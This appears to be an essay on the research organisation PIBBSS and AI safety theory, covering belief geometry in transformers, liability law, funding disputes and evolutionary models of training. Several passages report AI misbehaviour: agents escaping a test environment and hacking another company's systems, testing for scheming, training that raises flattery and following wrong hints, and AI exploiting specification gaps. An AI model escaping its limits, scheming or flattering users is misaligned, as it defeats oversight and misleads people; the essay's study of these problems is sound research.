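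In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to change the predictions of Shai's network by editing its beliefs. When they located the beliefs by ordinary regression, as Shai's group had, the edits barely changed the output, because the regression had put its weight on directions in which the network's activity hardly varies. Regression with a penalty on large weights found different directions, and edits along those cut the error about a hundredfold. So the network does seem to use beliefs, but the original method located them poorly.

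Other work has studied more complex settings. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five independent processes whose outputs they had merged into single symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but the networks used about 10, enough to track each process separately. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents that respond to each other, and could edit a network's belief about one agent at a time. Fernando Rosas, the complexity scientist whom PIBBSS recruited as an affiliate, co-authored both papers.

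The most direct test on large language models is *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), by Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Shai. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. The language models learned to predict the letters well with no further training. Regressions recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. When the researchers replaced one belief with another, the predictions shifted to match the new belief, while a random replacement had no such effect. However, they chose processes that the language models could predict, and they cannot rule out that the edits worked only through the part of a belief that determines the prediction of the next letter. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained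 LLMs* (2026), by Dai, Gao and colleagues, also probes pretrained models for beliefs about hidden Markov models.

Ordinary language is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the variable moderately well (an R² of 0.49). Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs as it processed web text. Five of the 13 candidates passed the main test. Only one of those five, which apparently concerns grammatical person, also scored highly when Levinson used it to steer the model. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

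So the result holds for large language models, at least when they read artificial sequences. For ordinary text it remains a promising hypothesis. Alignment is about the goals an AI system pursues, but these experiments are about a network's predictions, and nobody has yet shown that belief geometry reveals a bad goal.

### What the success says about the bet

Shai's career fits PIBBSS's founding idea better than computational mechanics does. Shai, a neuroscientist with over a decade of research on intelligent behaviour, moved into AI safety and did influential work there, as PIBBSS had hoped such people would. But computational mechanics describes an ideal predictor rather than drawing an analogy with a brain or a market, and Shai's group tested that description on real networks. In Ammann's terms, the group's work is idealisation checked by tinkering, with little intelligence-in-the-wild.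 It shows that theories from outside machine learning can make precise and surprising predictions about neural networks, but not that organisms or institutions are a good source of such theories.

PIBBSS's share of the credit is also uncertain. Ammann cited the project as a great example of how the organisation can develop an early idea, but added that Shai's ideas "were already relatively mature". PIBBSS's contribution was mainly practical. It says its engineers significantly improved the quality and speed of the experiments, and its research director, Lucas Teixeira, is a co-author of the 2024 paper. PIBBSS also helped run a hackathon that June, where one entrant found the same geometry in a different type of network. Another entrant hand-built a transformer that solves one of the paper's tasks without storing beliefs in a form that a linear regression can read, which shows that the task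 doesn't require the geometry, though training tends to produce it.

### Liability law and decision theory

Weil's project is the clearest success for the social half of the founding idea, because a law professor applied tort law directly to AI. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, which gives companies a reason to be careful. This incentive fails for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than any company owns or any insurer would cover, and might leave no one to bring a suit. Weil proposed combining strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless, with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

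The punitive damages would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If one kind of minor AI accident is a thousand times as common as a related $1 trillion disaster, an extra $1 billion in damages for each minor accident would charge developers for the full expected cost of the disaster. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, with no past cases to go on. PIBBSS cites favourable reviews from AI safety researchers and coverage by the news site Vox as evidence of influence.

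Soto's project, also from 2023, was much more abstract. It concerned updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. In one puzzle, someone flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they give the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after the coin lands tails. An ordinary agent refuses, because by then paying can only lose it money. The puzzle gets harder if the outcome depends on a mathematical fact that the agent could work out for itself, because the agent must then decide how much to calculate before it settles on a plan.

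Soto looked for an algorithm that handles this harder version. According to Ammann and Nešić, Soto found one with many of the desired properties, though it lacks some important ones, and the project also identified which of those properties conflict. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who works on such problems, gave Soto a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in the field. His forecast is about Soto rather than the algorithm, which has no experimental test.

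## The dispute over speculative theory and experiments on current AI

Few funders will pay for work like Soto's, which nobody can test yet and which may take years to matter. That was one reason Ryan Kidd, a physicist by training and now the chief executive of MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024. He explained the gift in a LessWrong post, and Ammann, the new leaders of PIBBSS, a mentor and several sceptics argued in the comments about what kind of research the organisation should back.

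### Kidd's case for strange ideas

Kidd saw PIBBSS as insurance in case a popular plan fails. Many researchers hope to build an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, then have it work on the harder problems. Kidd calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". The plan could fail if nobody manages to build one, or if AI abilities jump too suddenly for anyone to use it. Blue-sky research, meaning basic research with no near-term application and a low chance of a large benefit, might then be critical. It might also be useful if powerful AI arrives later than Kidd expects. He still preferred the mix at MATS, where about half of the technical research is applied. But AI companies and MATS already do plenty of applied work, so he was glad that someone specialised in what they neglect.

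He also wanted more of the researchers MATS calls "connectors", who turn exploratory theory into experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. AI safety employers seldom look for connectors, but the few connectors who succeed tend to found organisations. Kidd thought a connector needs 12 to 24 months of training. MATS ran for ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose applicants for their fit with its mentors rather than for their own ideas. The PIBBSS Fellowship is also too short by that standard. This argument supports the affiliate programme, where researchers can stay for up to a year, more than the summer fellowship, which has drawn most of the grant money.

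Kidd worried most that PIBBSS might drift towards "more mainstream AI interpretability", which is easier to fund, and leave strange ideas without support. He also asked it to publish how it chooses people and research priorities. He admitted that he did not know how to evaluate speculative research himself. A donor in that position has to rely on PIBBSS's judgement, which is easier to trust if PIBBSS explains it.

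Nešić explained how PIBBSS selected applicants. Board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS well read CVs and letters, then judged trial tasks that included a research proposal. Interviews and matching with mentors came last. PIBBSS had raised its standards as it became better known, so the number of people who passed the first stage had stayed the same for two years. It found affiliates through personal recommendations and a few small public rounds.

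Nešić's reply described the steps for applicants but not what the judges looked for. He also did not explain how PIBBSS ranked lines of research, though he expected its scouting team to publish a first report on research directions within a month. PIBBSS set out to reach people in fields that have no contact with AI safety, and personal recommendation is an awkward way to find them. Clem, who had led that year's fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS did not do this very well, and wanted scrutiny from outside AI safety too.

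### Why PIBBSS changed its strategy

Ammann's disappointment with the research from the first two years led her to rethink the programme from the summer of 2023, and the strategy began to change in early 2024. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because the theorists never had to turn abstract ideas into something they could measure or build. She argued that without experiments, theorists cannot easily tell what to work on next or whether they are making progress. She still wanted PIBBSS to start from ambitious theory, but also to look for ways to test it on a real system. Projects without a test would still be welcome, but finding a test should be a priority.

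Ammann proposed "Idea Readiness Levels" to describe where PIBBSS could help most. The name comes from Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to rate a technology from 1, when someone has only observed the basic principle, to 9, when it works in regular use. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1 to 3 up to levels 5 to 7. Ideas at the higher levels have some early evidence behind them and other researchers have begun to discuss them, so they can attract support elsewhere. At the lower levels, she saw few places where anyone could quickly test an idea and find its weak points. She did not define the individual levels, which makes it hard to check whether PIBBSS has moved an idea from one to another. Her best example, Shai's work, had started fairly high on the scale.

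She thought about 10 to 15% of fellows should have a background or project in experimental machine learning, and above 20% she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. A mentor who worked on interpretability argued for 10 to 20%, with about half of those fellows in interpretability. In the mentor's experience, theorists and experimenters both learned a lot from sharing a programme. The mentor also denied that PIBBSS would simply duplicate MATS, arguing that a very selective programme that ranks applicants by competence tends to lose some diversity of background, and that interpretability is a young field that needs strange ideas as much as any other.

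In a cohort of 20, Ammann's and the mentor's percentages differ by one or two people. By the organisers' approximate count, two fellows had already run machine-learning experiments in 2022. The percentages therefore matter less than what PIBBSS asks of the theorists, who make up the rest of the cohort.

Teixeira had stronger preferences than Ammann about speculative theory and experiments on current AI. He denied that PIBBSS was abandoning blue-sky research, by which he meant the search for new concepts without pressure for short-term applications. But he favoured early experiments on neural networks over an older approach in which researchers begin with philosophy, turn the results into mathematics and leave engineering for last. This preference influenced the choice of affiliates, but he did not want it to govern the fellowship, where mentors made the final choice. He also saw a case for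 hosting more traditional theory after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved away from it.

The positions PIBBSS has offered since then only partly bear out Kidd's fear. For its first winter fellowship, PIBBSS still invited applicants from evolutionary biology, philosophy and "the humanities more broadly". The Toronto postdocs are in interpretability, but hardly the mainstream kind. If PIBBSS has drifted, it has been towards theoretical physics. The topics PrincInt listed for the postdocs include mean field theory, which replaces the many influences on each part of a system with an average, and renormalisation, which physicists use to relate a system's small-scale details to its large-scale behaviour.

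### Does new theory need quick feedback?

Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted Teixeira's reading of history. He accepted that the founders of new sciences had somehow learned from evidence, but thought they had often done so in ways that looked nothing like the normal science or engineering of their day. He found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot (who worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines) or Claude Shannon (who founded information theory) crediting their work to "immediate feedback loops" with the systems around them, and he asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

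Teixeira said it would. He agreed that methods change when a new science forms, and suspected that he and Scholl disagreed only about how much they change. But he rejected the idea that researchers need a long period of philosophy before they experiment merely because the AI they worry about does not exist yet. He added that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industrial advances of their time.

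Darwin, Carnot and Shannon clearly gained from contact with real systems. Carnot wrote about steam engines, and Shannon worked at a telephone company's research laboratory. But little of this work was quick. Darwin returned from the voyage of the Beagle in 1836 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and Carnot reasoned about a perfect engine that nobody could build. A programme that insisted on early experiments would probably have suited Shannon better than Darwin. These examples support Teixeira's claim that theorists should stay close to real systems, but they also count against expecting a test within one summer or one six-month contract.

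### Do natural systems still add anything?

When Ammann made her argument in 2022, researchers had little access to anything like the AI they feared, so an ant colony seemed almost as good a guide as a language model. Current AI is much closer to what they feared. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers can now study a real case of AI breaking out of its limits.

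Teixeira had answered two years earlier that current models are also proxy systems. They are probably better proxies for future AI than organisms or markets are, but people who forget that they are proxies will make mistakes. Later developments support him. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals, used to focus on evaluating the latest models. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it explained that such tests had become its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now studies how trends in training shape behaviour.

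That leaves room for theory, but the theory need not come from nature. For PIBBSS and Ammann's case to hold, researchers have to learn something from natural systems that they would not learn by studying AI directly. The best recent candidate for such an insight comes from evolutionary biology, which PIBBSS's first fellows had found so hard to apply.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning changes behaviour that nobody meant to reward. They compare this to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. For AI training, the researchers treat a model's possible answers as a population. A training step makes some answers more common and others rarer. The average level of a trait, such as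 flattery, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The first term, a covariance, is positive if the answers that gain probability tend to show the trait. The second term measures changes in *s* for the same answer. It is zero for any trait that people can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

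Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering (*s* = 1) and half are not (*s* = 0). A training step makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely (ω = 1.2) and each of the others 0.8 times as likely (ω = 0.8). The average of ω*s* is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The average of ω is 1 and the average of *s* is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers, whether or not the reward had anything to do with flattery.

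In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect. The sum of the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

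The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The equation follows from the definitions, so it cannot be false, and the experiment mainly confirms that the researchers can estimate its terms from a sample. Calculating ω also requires the model from after each training step, so the equation can account for a change but not predict it. The researchers did not need to borrow the equation from biology, since they derived it from scratch and only then recognised it as the Price equation, which George Price had published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

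Even so, biologists have half a century of experience with the equation, including cases where the second term causes problems. Soubki and colleagues ran into this problem when they tracked features inside a network, because training can change how the network represents a feature. They avoided it by freezing the layers they measured, which they concede may be impractical in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers another way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common.

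Other evolutionary models are easier to write down than to test. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) borrows one in which selection favours whatever makes a population grow fastest in the long run. The population consists of copies of one AI agent. Each copy must choose between two objectives, and people keep the copies whose choice they reward. All the copies face the same conditions at once, so if they all make the same choice, the line dies out the first time people reward the other choice. Selection therefore favours some variety.

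Some borrowings from biology fail because nobody can say what is being selected. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with the idea that circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, compete to survive training as organisms compete to survive in nature. But the essay concluded that predictions from this idea depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and that the obvious definitions seem inconsistent. The Darwinian picture "sidesteps the hard part of the problem", which is to define a circuit. Soubki and colleagues avoided this difficulty because an answer, unlike a circuit, has clear boundaries.

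In these cases, evolutionary biology has supplied the mathematics and questions, and AI has supplied the evidence. Page reasons in the other direction, using the problems of designing AI agents to explain why human minds work as they do. Ammann expected analogies to be most useful where people understand one system much better than the other. As researchers learn more about AI, it will more often be the system they understand better.

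### Can basic research pay off in time?

A commenter named James doubted that good theory would change what AI developers do. His argument depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment is much easier in a slow takeoff because developers have time to find and fix faults. James thought that all the prominent approaches relied heavily on a slow takeoff, and that developers would use them no matter how much good theory existed. Those methods will probably work if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast they will fail, and developers will not have used the better theory.

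James saw two possible ways around this problem. Researchers might produce strong enough evidence of a fast takeoff to make the leading developers pause or change their plans. Or theorists might find a method so good that developers would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. He considered both unlikely, but noted that an unlikely payoff can still justify some extra work.

Kidd replied that his case depended less on the speed of takeoff than on how soon powerful AI arrives. He thought theoretical work on agent foundations would be useful mainly in two scenarios. In the first, AI progress slows for long enough that theorists can finish their work. In the second, developers build AI systems that can do alignment research, governments or companies halt work on anything stronger, and the AI systems try to work out how to align superintelligence. People would then have to judge what the systems produced,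 and existing theory would help them.

James found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but remained unsure how much it was worth. People who understand the known ideas can check the remaining work if it mostly applies those ideas, but if it takes a series of new concepts, each building on the last, human overseers may soon be lost however well they have prepared. He also suggested that long projects could wait until a halt had begun. That would save money on theory, but it is hard to reconcile with Kidd's point about connectors, the people who can link theory to experiment. If training one takes a year or two, a halt could be well under way before the new overseers were ready.

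This scenario is closer than it was in 2024. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted three researchers from AI companies for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the process in which AI systems help to build better ones. As AI systems do more research, Kidd's argument depends more on people's ability to check that research and less on theories they might finish by themselves.

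Clem rejected the assumption that basic research is only for emergencies, arguing that a better understanding of agency and learning would help in many scenarios and could improve ordinary alignment work fairly soon. Shai's project is a good example, since researchers had extended it from toy networks to large language models within two years.

According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Kidd and three others gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety. But Manifund chose this example to raise money for its own programme. The grant also reflects a funder's confidence in the research, which could still prove of little use for alignment.

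### Recruiting with problems instead of parallels

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, also wants researchers from other fields but tries to attract them differently. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, made the case in a talk on 28 October 2025, and colleagues published a written version in 2026. He estimated that alignment has received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. A new approach is therefore more likely to transform the subject than it would be in a mature science. He took his examples from theoretical computer science. One was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line and grew from the idea that some calculations are easy to do but hard to undo.

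PIBBSS began by asking what researchers in other fields know about intelligent behaviour. Irving instead wants alignment researchers to write down precise problems in the language of each discipline, and to state what each formulation leaves out. A complexity theorist can then work on a protocol in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, without having to believe that neural networks resemble anything in nature. Economists, physicists and cognitive scientists would get problems stated in their own terms. This spares newcomers the work of translating between fields, which held back many of the first PIBBSS fellows.

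It also assumes that somebody already knows which problems to pose. Irving concedes that the core concepts of alignment are still fuzzy and that nobody knows how hard the task is. In a possible world he calls "Adversaria", capable AI systems exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a partial solution may only create false confidence. In another, "Basinland", training tends to pull a model towards good behaviour once it gets close enough, and several partial solutions can add up to a whole one. Researchers would need to pose different problems in each world, and Irving thinks finding out which one we live in is among the most valuable work.

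PIBBSS's looser method has the advantage that an outsider who arrives with a different theory of agency might notice that a problem is badly posed, whereas one who receives a finished problem has little reason to question it. Irving's method makes failure easier to recognise, because the problem statement specifies in advance what would count as a solution. He defends deliberately simplified models, but agrees with Ammann that the resulting ideas should then be tested on real systems, and he wants AI companies to do this.
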